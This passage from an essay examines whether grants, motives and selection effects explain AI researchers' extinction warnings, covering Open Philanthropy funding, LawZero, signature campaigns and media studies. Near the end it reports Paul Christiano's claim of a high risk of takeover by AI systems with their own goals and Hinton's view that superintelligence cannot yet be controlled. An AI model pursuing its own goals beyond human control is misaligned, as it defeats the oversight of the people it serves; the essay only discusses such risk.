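The grant is a poor explanation for Bengio's alarm in 2023. If money had been enough to make him warn the public, he could have started in 2018, but he waited until ChatGPT came out. It also wasn't much money for him, since his institute was already fairly well funded and he told Open Philanthropy that $400,000 a year was all he could usefully spend on safety. More likely, the grant brought his laboratory into contact with safety researchers. Open Philanthropy had hoped his students would talk to its advisers and other grantees, and those contacts may have helped Bengio when he started reading about AI safety in earnest.

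Open Philanthropy has also given Mila $2 million over two years for safety research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research*. It gave another $237,931 for a project on AI consciousness with Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

### Who pays for LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict things without goals of its own. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) put its initial funding at about $30 million. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) named five donors: Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences (backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

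That list is less varied than it looks. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosts donor-advised funds, whose owners recommend where the money should go, and LawZero now credits one of these funds to Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But the Gates Foundation, which is not an AI risk funder, made a grant in August 2025 that brought the total to more than $35 million.

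Effective altruist donors stopped being LawZero's main source of funding in September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, roughly six times what it had raised by August 2025. The early donors may still have been essential, because without them LawZero might not have existed for the two governments to fund. But every donation to LawZero came after Bengio's 2023 warning, so none can have caused it.

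LawZero's founders made it a non-profit partly to insulate it from "market and government pressures". It now stands to get most of its money from two governments, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has donated computing power. Canada's AI minister welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). So Canada has an industrial reason to support LawZero as well as a safety one.

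### Hinton, Pineau and Parson

Brownell examined Open Philanthropy's grants in Canada and the links between worried scientists and donors, and named no grant to Hinton. Hinton may have had support that nobody reported, but he needed it less than most because he worked for Google. In 2015, before Open Philanthropy's AI programme began, he had already stated his main reason for doubting human control of AI. Leaving Google to speak freely presumably cost him money, although at 75 he gave up less than a younger scientist would have.

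The same 2017 award supported both Pineau and Bengio. Pineau went on to help lead AI research at Meta, and no leader from Meta signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the award didn't turn every recipient into a public campaigner. Meta's salaries and Yann LeCun's influence there may have discouraged her from becoming one.

Grants can also change what established scholars work on. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $1,536,222 to UCLA's law school for a fellowship, research and meetings on AI policy, according to *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* (2017). Edward Parson, who led the work, was best known for his research on climate change and the ozone layer. He may have found AI alarming already, but without the grant he would probably have spent less time on it.

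### What the order of events can show

Russell had published his concern before Open Philanthropy funded him, so its money didn't cause that concern. The hope of a grant is harder to rule out as a motive, because Open Philanthropy had discussed funding with him several times before 2016. But nobody could have been seeking effective altruist money in 1995, and as late as 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend even MIRI for a grant.

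We can learn less from dates about why someone keeps a belief. By 2021 Russell's centre was receiving about $2.4 million a year to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and it could have lost that funding if he had decided those risks were small. Nothing suggests that he was tempted to. Still, his warnings from 2014 and earlier are better evidence of what he thinks than his later ones, because he had less to lose then by changing his mind.

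Bengio's 2017 grant shows how money might narrow a researcher's choice of topics, because a grantee who wanted a renewal had a reason to stay close to the funder's interests. Open Philanthropy planned to talk to him about his results after six months and every year after that. Its staff wrote that they would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of it on research they didn't find promising. He was free to change projects, though, and they expected researchers to disagree in such a new field.

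Defenders reply that funders naturally support people who already agree with them, much as a cancer charity supports people who want to cure cancer. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for choosing Russell and Bengio support this. But if funders choose people who already agree with them, a list of grantees doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 professors are worried about extinction and a donor funds 40 of those 100. Every grantee is worried, even though the grants changed nobody's mind and 95% of the professors are not worried.

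### Do grants sway junior researchers?

Kyunghyun Cho thinks effective altruist money affects whether junior researchers enter AI safety and what they study there. "Academics are always craving funding," he told Brownell. According to VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears*, Cho still respects Hinton and Bengio, his former supervisor, but warns against treating anyone as a "hero scientist".

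Open Philanthropy would probably not dispute that its grants influence researchers' careers, because it intended them to. Its staff hoped that Russell's centre would lead more researchers to work on AI safety. They chose Bengio partly because many of the most talented young researchers passed through his laboratory. Cho and the foundation disagree about whether this influence is healthy.

More recent grants pay for students directly. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave ERA about $2.3 million for two research fellowship programmes and a conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, which reproduces the grant record. Two grants totalling $380,800 supported a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, where undergraduates and graduate students work on AI and other existential risks.

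These amounts don't show whether the fellowships change what students believe, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Comparing fellows with other students would be misleading, because worried students are more likely to apply. If 60% of applicants were already worried but only 20% of other students were, fellows would be about three times as likely as other students to be worried, even if the programme persuaded no one. The organisations that run the fellowships could fairly easily compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, because they know who those applicants were.

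Cho is probably right that senior researchers are harder to sway. Bengio could have turned down Open Philanthropy's $1.6 million and carried on, whereas a doctoral student with only one offer has little choice. But junior people sometimes become worried without being funded. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the Canadian campaigner, was persuaded by books in 2015, seven years before he received $87,000 and $17,000 from an effective altruist fund.

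Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that he became interested in the subject through 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice as part of the effective altruism movement. VentureBeat reports that he denies ever having been an effective altruist, although his center depended on Open Philanthropy's money. His concern may well have come before any grant. For people like Hendrycks, that order can show that they were financially independent at the start of their careers, but not that they formed their views independently of the movement.

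### Far more money in industry

AI companies have much more to spend than effective altruist donors. In November 2016, Google announced $3.36 million for a team that Bengio led, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave him eight months later. *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes such corporate grants as a way to gain a foothold in universities and keep up with competitors.

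The gap has since grown much larger. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million of grants in 2025, including nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. The same article puts Anthropic's value at around $1.5 trillion when it offered shares to the public. A company's value isn't directly comparable to a year of grants, so it is more useful to consider what one person could gain. Someone who owned 0.01% of Anthropic would have shares worth $150 million, five times what LawZero initially raised from all its donors. Grants also mostly pay for students, staff and equipment rather than adding to a researcher's personal wealth, as shares do.

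A senior AI researcher who wanted to get rich would therefore do better to join a company than to warn about extinction. This is good evidence that greed doesn't explain the warnings of Russell, Bengio or Hinton, but weaker evidence that company money makes people play down the danger. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement, and both gave loud warnings in September 2026, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). An employee can believe that AI might kill everyone and still accept a salary for building it, so the pay is more likely to discourage them from concluding that the company should stop than from believing in the danger.

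The two sources of money also overlap. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that much of Anthropic's start-up funding came from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Many effective altruists also work at the leading AI companies, and Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to these companies. If Moskovitz and Tallinn kept their shares, Anthropic's success has given them more money for research into the dangers of AI, and they have a financial interest in a company that is building it.

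American academics may now face pressure from the government too, because those who depend on defence grants have a reason not to sound like effective altruists. DARPA, which was one of Russell's funders in 2016, is run by the Department of War, and in September 2026 the department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini reports that other Trump officials have joined in the attacks.

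## Motives other than money

A researcher who accepts no grants can still have bad reasons for warning about AI. Critics have accused Hinton and other worried scientists of wanting attention, exaggerating the importance of what they built, or trying to redeem themselves late in life. They have also accused AI companies of stoking fear to attract investors and burden rivals. Each accusation implies which people would give warnings and when, so it can be checked against the record.

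### Attention and importance

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found Google's main deep learning team, argued in his newsletter, The Batch, that attention can motivate alarm about AI. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he wrote that he had seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, get praise or publicity, become more alarmist, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they had said. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the US Senate, he added that visibility brings speaker fees, but acknowledged that some worried people are sincere.

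If Ng is right, a scientist's claims should grow more extreme with fame. Hinton has certainly become more famous. By the end of 2024, strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced over the intercom that he was on board, according to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). But his claims barely changed. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he recalled guessing a year earlier that AI would probably outsmart people in 5 to 20 years, and said his guess was now 4 to 19. He also called people "crazy" if they were certain that AI will take over or certain that it won't. A year later he was proposing a remedy, which he didn't have in 2023. Hinton doesn't fit Ng's pattern, though other people may (Ng names nobody).

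Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, suspects that vanity motivates some warnings about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) repeats the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, calling your invention a threat to humanity is a way to call it important without boasting.

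An inventor with that motive would probably have thought highly of his invention all along, but Hinton believed for most of his career that brains were better than anything he was building. Sun reported in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) that Hinton told the interviewer Jany Hejuan Zhao that without him AI "might have been delayed a week or two". This remark is weaker evidence of modesty than it seems, because he was explaining why he didn't feel guilty, and anyone facing blame would like to have made little difference. In 2023 he had given Lazarus a similar reason and called it "the standard excuse".

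Pride is a better explanation for Hinton's belief that chatbots understand language. Most AI researchers once thought neural networks were hopeless, and he spent decades proving them wrong. In an October 2024 phone call published on the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) page, he said he hoped the award would make him more credible when he says that "these things really do understand what they're saying". He has reason to want that to be true whether or not AI is dangerous. Pride gives him much less reason to think that people will lose control of AI, since an inventor could be just as proud of a machine that cured diseases and stayed under human control.

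### Regret and loyalty

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, thinks Hinton is making amends. She left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a military drone contract. In a May 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called his warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he hadn't supported Timnit Gebru and others when they took real risks to oppose harms AI was already causing.

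A man seeking redemption would normally admit guilt, but Hinton keeps denying it. He told Lazarus in 2023 that he didn't really have regrets. In 2024 he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances but wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). People sometimes deny guilt they feel, but if admitting and denying guilt are both signs of a redemption tour, nothing he says about guilt could count against the idea.

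People feel guilty about helping to build something dangerous only once they think it's dangerous, so guilt can explain why someone campaigns but not how they came to be worried. A wish for purpose could work the same way. Hinton told Zhao that his mission had always been to understand how the brain learns, that he had "sort of failed", and that at 77 he was too old for research and saw his mission as warning people. That probably helps to explain why he gives so many interviews. Whittaker's complaint about whom he didn't support could be right even if AI is as dangerous as he thinks.

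Loyalty is another possible motive, because Hinton was Bengio's mentor and they spoke out within weeks of each other. Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Readers have only his word for that, but he spoke out before Hinton, which a loyal follower wouldn't normally do. LeCun is stronger evidence against loyalty, because he worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and still disagrees with both men. Bengio's student David Krueger had been worried for about a decade before Bengio was. If anything, loyalty should have kept Hinton and Bengio quiet, since many of their friends and former students build AI for a living.

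### Hype and rules that burden rivals

Ng suggests that some entrepreneurs talk about danger to attract investors, because a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Andreessen is more concerned with regulation. He borrows economists' comparison to Prohibition in the United States, when devout Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers got rich from it. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe the technology is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if strict rules kept out start-ups and open-source competitors.

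This does little to explain the scientists' beliefs, because a company can exploit a professor's fear without having caused it. Andreessen accepts that the Baptists are sincere and that some of them are "actual innovators". LeCun made a similar distinction in autumn 2023 when, according to Business Insider, he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to ban open research. Andreessen also says that some Baptists are secretly bootleggers, because universities and think tanks pay them to attack AI. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed a link behind that claim and found Stanford researchers who had reported AI's benefits as well as their concerns.

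Executives are easier to suspect of a financial motive. If warnings help sell AI, the executives with the most to sell should give the strongest ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei do talk about catastrophe, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. In 2016, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He therefore didn't invent the worry to sell ChatGPT, although he may already have been thinking about starting a company.

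LeCun also rejects the idea that fear is good for business. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called Altman's and Amodei's warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He wasn't trying to excuse them, since he thinks both are wrong about the danger and called Amodei "deluded". He and Ng could both be right if talk of extinction frightens the public but impresses investors.

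If companies want rules that burden their rivals, they should support strict laws when legislators propose them. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most powerful models. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the bill's main duties would have fallen on the big companies themselves. Ng instead suspects self-interest in a prominent backer of the bill, who stood to gain from helping AI companies comply with it.

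### What it cost to speak

In the same exchange with Ng and LeCun, Hinton cited his own departure from Google as a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". Two years later he took much of that back, calling the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth", according to Business Today (2025). He said he had left because he was 75 and couldn't program effectively any more. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at that age.

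Leaving Google was therefore not much of a sacrifice for Hinton, but it does suggest that his salary had discouraged him from speaking about AI's risks. In 2023 he told PBS that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves. He told another interviewer that he couldn't discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business "as long as I'm paid by Google", a remark that Fast Company repeated.

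Bengio's difficulty in accepting the risk was mostly psychological. He told TIME it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". In his 2023 essay, he argued that most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they find it painful to think that their work could be destructive, and they dismiss the idea or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He admitted to "looking the other way" himself after reading Russell's book.

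Bengio's theory fits the record better than the charges of vanity or guilt do. It predicts that people who have spent their careers on AI will be slow to worry about it, and both he and Hinton had known the argument for years before new systems made it hard to ignore. If Bengio is right about the pressure to look away, then Barnett's reasoning about people who hoped for the opposite answer applies to those who accepted the argument anyway, and their agreement is stronger evidence for it.

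The theory is also convenient for Bengio, because it makes worried people look brave and everyone else look in denial. To his credit, he included himself when he asked people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty, and he mentioned his love for a 20-month-old grandson. That love is a good reason to care about the next 80 years, but it isn't evidence of what will happen.

### The same test for people who aren't worried

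Almost every motive that might make a researcher warn about AI could make another researcher dismiss the danger.

| Motive | Why it might lead to a warning | Why it might lead to a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reporters quote prophets of doom | They also quote eminent contrarians |
| Pride in one's work | An invention that could end the world must be important | A life's work should not turn out to be a disaster |
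| Conscience | Speaking out makes up for having built AI | If AI is safe, there is nothing to make up for |
| Colleagues | Some are campaigning | Many are building AI |
| Business | Fear may attract investors or bring rules that burden rivals | Calm may attract customers and keep regulators away |

LeCun has had business reasons of his own. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models and would have suffered from the restrictions he warned Hinton about. He now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported in June that he was raising $1 billion for the company. In Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he called large language models intrinsically unsafe and a dead end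 on the way to human-level intelligence. Both claims would please his investors. A slowdown in AI development could also have hurt his company. In October he rejected calls for one and told a meeting in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

LeCun was already unafraid of AI in 2023, before he founded AMI Labs, so the company can't have caused that view. He more likely founded it because of his existing views on language models, much as Russell founded his centre because of his existing views on risk. It's harder to rule out an effect from LeCun's years at Meta. Business Today reported Hinton saying of Google that nobody can take a company's money without being swayed by its interests. The same reasoning would apply to Meta's staff and to scientists who take grants from donors worried about AI.

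Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. The same caution applies to him, because he makes money when AI companies grow. Ng told the Senate that fear of contributing to extinction was keeping students out of AI, which he considered a loss to them and to society. Fewer students would also mean less business for Ng, whose company teaches AI courses. He does disclose that he strongly favours the AI community and open source, and he says that motives are hard to guess and that arguments on the substance should matter most.

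### How far the motives cancel

Barnett's expert is right five times in six, so an honest warning from this expert multiplies the odds of danger by 5, and an honest dismissal divides them by 5. Now suppose that one expert in five would warn whatever the evidence showed, and that nobody has a motive to dismiss the danger. About 87% of the experts would then warn if the danger were real, and 33% would if it weren't. A warning would therefore multiply the odds by only 2.6, while a dismissal would still divide them by 5. A reader who starts at 50% and hears one warning and one dismissal should put the probability of danger at about 34%.

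If another one in five would dismiss the danger whatever the evidence, a warning and a dismissal each shift the odds by a factor of about 2.3, in opposite directions, and a reader who starts at 50% and hears one of each stays there. The opposing motives cancel out because the two groups are the same size, but they still make every expert's opinion weaker evidence. Nobody knows the groups' real sizes among AI researchers. A critic who discounts only the worried scientists assumes that no researchers would dismiss the danger regardless of the evidence.

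### Timing, tone and content

Motives are much better at explaining when people speak and how dramatic they sound. Retirement helps explain why Hinton spoke out in 2023 instead of 2021. In 2015, Altman wrote of a threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and by September 2026 he was giving loud warnings again. His company's changing needs may well explain some of those shifts.

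A wish for attention doesn't explain why Hinton's argument is about digital copies that pool what they learn, since he could have had just as much attention by warning about killer robots or engineered viruses. Andreessen's theory of guilt and credit doesn't explain it either, because an inventor could express guilt about almost any danger. Anyone can check whether digital copies learn faster than people without knowing how Hinton feels about his career.

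Motives can still affect which arguments people accept, because they affect how hard people look for mistakes. A researcher who hopes AI is safe may accept the first reassuring argument, as Bengio thinks he did for years, and one who enjoys raising the alarm may accept the first frightening one. Someone with the opposite hope is more likely to keep checking the argument for mistakes. LeCun would be glad to find a flaw in Hinton's argument about control, so his attempts to find one are more useful to a reader than guesses about why Hinton made it.

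## How some warnings come to be heard

Even a researcher with no grant and no hidden motive can give the public a misleading picture of expert opinion if someone publicised them for their views. Similarly, a bad restaurant with enough customers can print only its five-star reviews on the menu, even if every reviewer was sincere and paid for their own meal. Statisticians call this a selection effect. It can arise with warnings about AI because organisers decide whom to ask for a signature and editors decide whose warning to print.

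### Collecting signatures in 2023

In late May 2023, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, emailed Ramón Brena, the retired researcher who had signed the pause letter over job losses and personal data, and invited him to sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark wanted to "mainstream and legitimize" debate about the worst risks, Brownell reports. Brena thought it over but felt that "something was off". He found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19, and he didn't sign.

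Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Brownell that it had contacted some people in its network because the sentence reflected a "shared goal" of reducing the risks of an unchecked AI race. Campaigns normally do this, but people in such a network are more likely than other researchers to be worried already. Richard Sutton, who had declined to sign the pause letter, guessed that nobody asked him about the second statement because his answer was obvious.

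The subject line also gave Brena a reason to sign that had nothing to do with AI: famous people were involved. Anyone who signed for that reason was partly repeating Hinton's and Bengio's opinion.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people had signed the statement by its launch. It is unclear how many people the organisers asked, so we can't tell what share agreed with them. 350 is most of 400 but very few of 10,000. A commenter on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* raised this, wondering whether the organisers' networks had simply not reached Meta and some other companies, but the replies were about Yann LeCun. Another commenter approved of leaving climate change out of the statement, because the aim was wide support and many people wouldn't rank AI alongside it. If the organisers reasoned the same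 way, they chose the wording, as well as the people they asked, with the number of signatures in mind.

### What ten famous names are worth

Suppose there are 1,000 eminent AI researchers, and 5% of them, about 50 people, would be alarmed about extinction even if the arguments for it were bad, perhaps because they are anxious by temperament or have misread the evidence. If the arguments were good, suppose 40%, or about 400, would be alarmed. An organiser who wants ten famous names can find them either way. If the researchers make up their minds separately, the chance that fewer than ten would be alarmed is less than one in a billion, even if the arguments are bad. The ten names therefore have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so a reader who sees them learns almost nothing about whether the arguments are good.

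A longer list is better evidence only if it is long compared with the group it came from. If bad arguments would alarm 5 per cent of people, they would alarm about 50 in a group of 1,000, so 350 names from that group would be strong evidence. But the 350 people who signed in 2023 included executives and engineers, and there are many thousands of those. In a group of 20,000, bad arguments would alarm about 1,000 people, more than enough to fill the list. A sceptic's list of ten eminent researchers who dismiss the danger has the same weakness.

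Names regain their weight if somebody fixes the list before finding out what the people on it think. Suppose a journalist asks the ten most cited researchers and reports every answer. With the same invented percentages, these are some of the possible results:

| Alarmed, out of ten | Chance if the arguments are bad | Chance if they are good | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.6% | 99 to 1 for bad arguments |
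| 1 | 32% | 4% | 8 to 1 for bad arguments |
| 2 | 7% | 12% | 1.6 to 1 for good arguments |
| 4 | 0.1% | 25% | 260 to 1 for good arguments |

Finding four alarmed researchers among ten chosen before their views were known is far better evidence than finding ten among ten picked by an organiser, because the first group might not have been alarmed at all. Real researchers influence each other, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

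Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, come fairly close to a list of this kind. The judges chose them for their work on neural networks, years before ChatGPT, and two of the three, Hinton and Bengio, now warn of catastrophe. On the invented percentages, that result is 40 times as likely if the arguments are good as if they are not. If Hinton and Bengio count as one opinion because they are close colleagues, the ratio drops to 5. Even 5 is too high, because anyone who picks these three today already knows what they went on to say.

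### Who paid the organisers

Open Philanthropy funded most of the Center for AI Safety's work. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement, and lists three others that bring the total to about $12.5 million. The last, $1.87 million in October 2023, was an "exit grant", which suggests that the foundation was ending its support soon after the statement, the center's most famous success. Nothing in these records suggests that anyone took money to sign, but the grants paid for an organisation with the time and contacts to collect signatures.

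The Future of Life Institute depends much less on effective altruist foundations. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute's *Finances* lists Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor "by far." This conflicts with Nirit Weiss-Blatt's figure of nearly 90% from Elon Musk, unless she leaves out Buterin's 2021 gift. The institute now refuses money from all companies trying to build general AI, including Musk's.

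Part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, so the Future of Life Institute hardly needs to raise money. In 2024 it spent about $17 million and took in $85,000 from individual and new donors. As the institute says, the endowment protects it from pressure by funders, but it can also keep campaigning whether or not anyone else finds its case convincing. In 2025 its total spending rose to $46.2 million, and its spending on media and outreach roughly tripled to $5.8 million.

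### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The institute launched a more ambitious statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice, an evangelical leader, the actor Stephen Fry and Prince Harry.

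That range of people is useful in politics because it shows that people in different parties share the worry. It is little help in judging whether superintelligence is dangerous, since Prince Harry, for example, has no special knowledge of the subject. But he attracts reporters, and his name comes before Hinton's in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015, but anyone could sign, so the growth mostly reflects publicity.

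A better statistic, from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, is that the signatories include "the two most cited scientists of all time" (presumably Bengio and Hinton). Organisers can't arrange who gets cited most, but someone did choose the cutoff of two. If the third and fourth most cited scientists had also signed, the newsletter would probably have mentioned the top four.

Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that "experts want to ban it", presumably meaning the experts who had signed. He also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This figure seems to come from the institute's own poll, in which 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The other 95% would include people who want only mild rules and people with no opinion. When the same poll asked more directly, 64% wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement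 that it is safe. Russell, one of the signatories, described the proposal differently, saying it was "not a ban" in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

### The Hinton Lectures

Speakers at an event are selected even more narrowly than signatories of a letter, because there is room for only a few. The AI Safety Foundation, which Hinton co-founded, has held the Hinton Lectures in Toronto every autumn since 2024. The foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the insurer Manulife, the telecoms company TELUS and the Global Risk Institute as partners and sponsors, so the listed backers aren't effective altruist donors. Hinton sits on the committee that nominates the lecturer. The other members are Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing group METR, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Roger Grosse, a Toronto professor who also works on Anthropic's alignment team.

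Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, was the lecturer for 9–11 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his shorter-term estimate. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

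Hinton had helped to choose Christiano as the speaker for a series about AI safety, so their agreement was unsurprising, though someone who read about the event might count them as two eminent scientists who agree. Christiano has also worked on alignment for more than a decade, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* shows $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy to the research centre he founded. Constantin's headline identifies him by the OpenAI board seat he had just taken, which makes his warning sound more like an admission from inside the industry. The discussion panels did little to widen the range of views, since three of the four panellists besides Christiano worked for the sponsors and partners.

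Effective altruist money has recently reached Hinton as well. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced US$700,000 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to support his work as a "global ambassador for AI safety". Hinton gave a reporter his view in 2015, so the gift can't have produced it, and he had already reached millions of people through podcasts and television. The gift may help more people hear him, and the foundation would be unlikely to make the same offer to a researcher with the opposite opinion.

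### What the news covers

Existential risks make up a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to find articles that reported harms and to sort the harms by type. Of 16,312 such articles, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, including privacy and bias, and 7.24% covered existential risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

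These percentages are rough. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, and in a check, the model put 14.6% of harms into a clearly wrong category. The period also includes most of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the average may hide a burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 7% versus 51%.

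Coverage of AI became more alarmed after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) classifies sentences by the kind of situation their words describe, and finds that a much larger share were about warnings after the release. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common, and readers could take them to mean anything from biased software to human extinction. Journalists put more weight than researchers on misinformation and deliberate misuse, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

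All three studies measure what the news is about, not whom reporters quote, so they can't show whether worried scientists get more attention than equally eminent dissenters. A fairly easy way to find out would be to count how often newspapers quote each of the 50 most cited AI researchers and compare the counts with each researcher's view of the risk.

### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain why the two concerns might compete. Anyone who multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the generations it would prevent gets a number so large that no present harm can match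 it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such warnings affect the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

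This is good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. But people can worry about both dangers at once, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction warnings could still displace other concerns there. The evidence on official agendas is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report left out bias and privacy to concentrate on the most advanced AI.

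Loi and colleagues' argument best fits effective altruist donors, who do rank causes by size. But if a donor like Moskovitz hadn't funded work on AI risk, he might have spent the money on malaria or farm animals rather than on research on biased software.

Some campaigners now think talking about extinction doesn't work very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that such talk has failed to mobilise people for long, and that jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. The Future of Life Institute has moved in the same direction. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from AI companion apps.

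## Surveys of AI researchers

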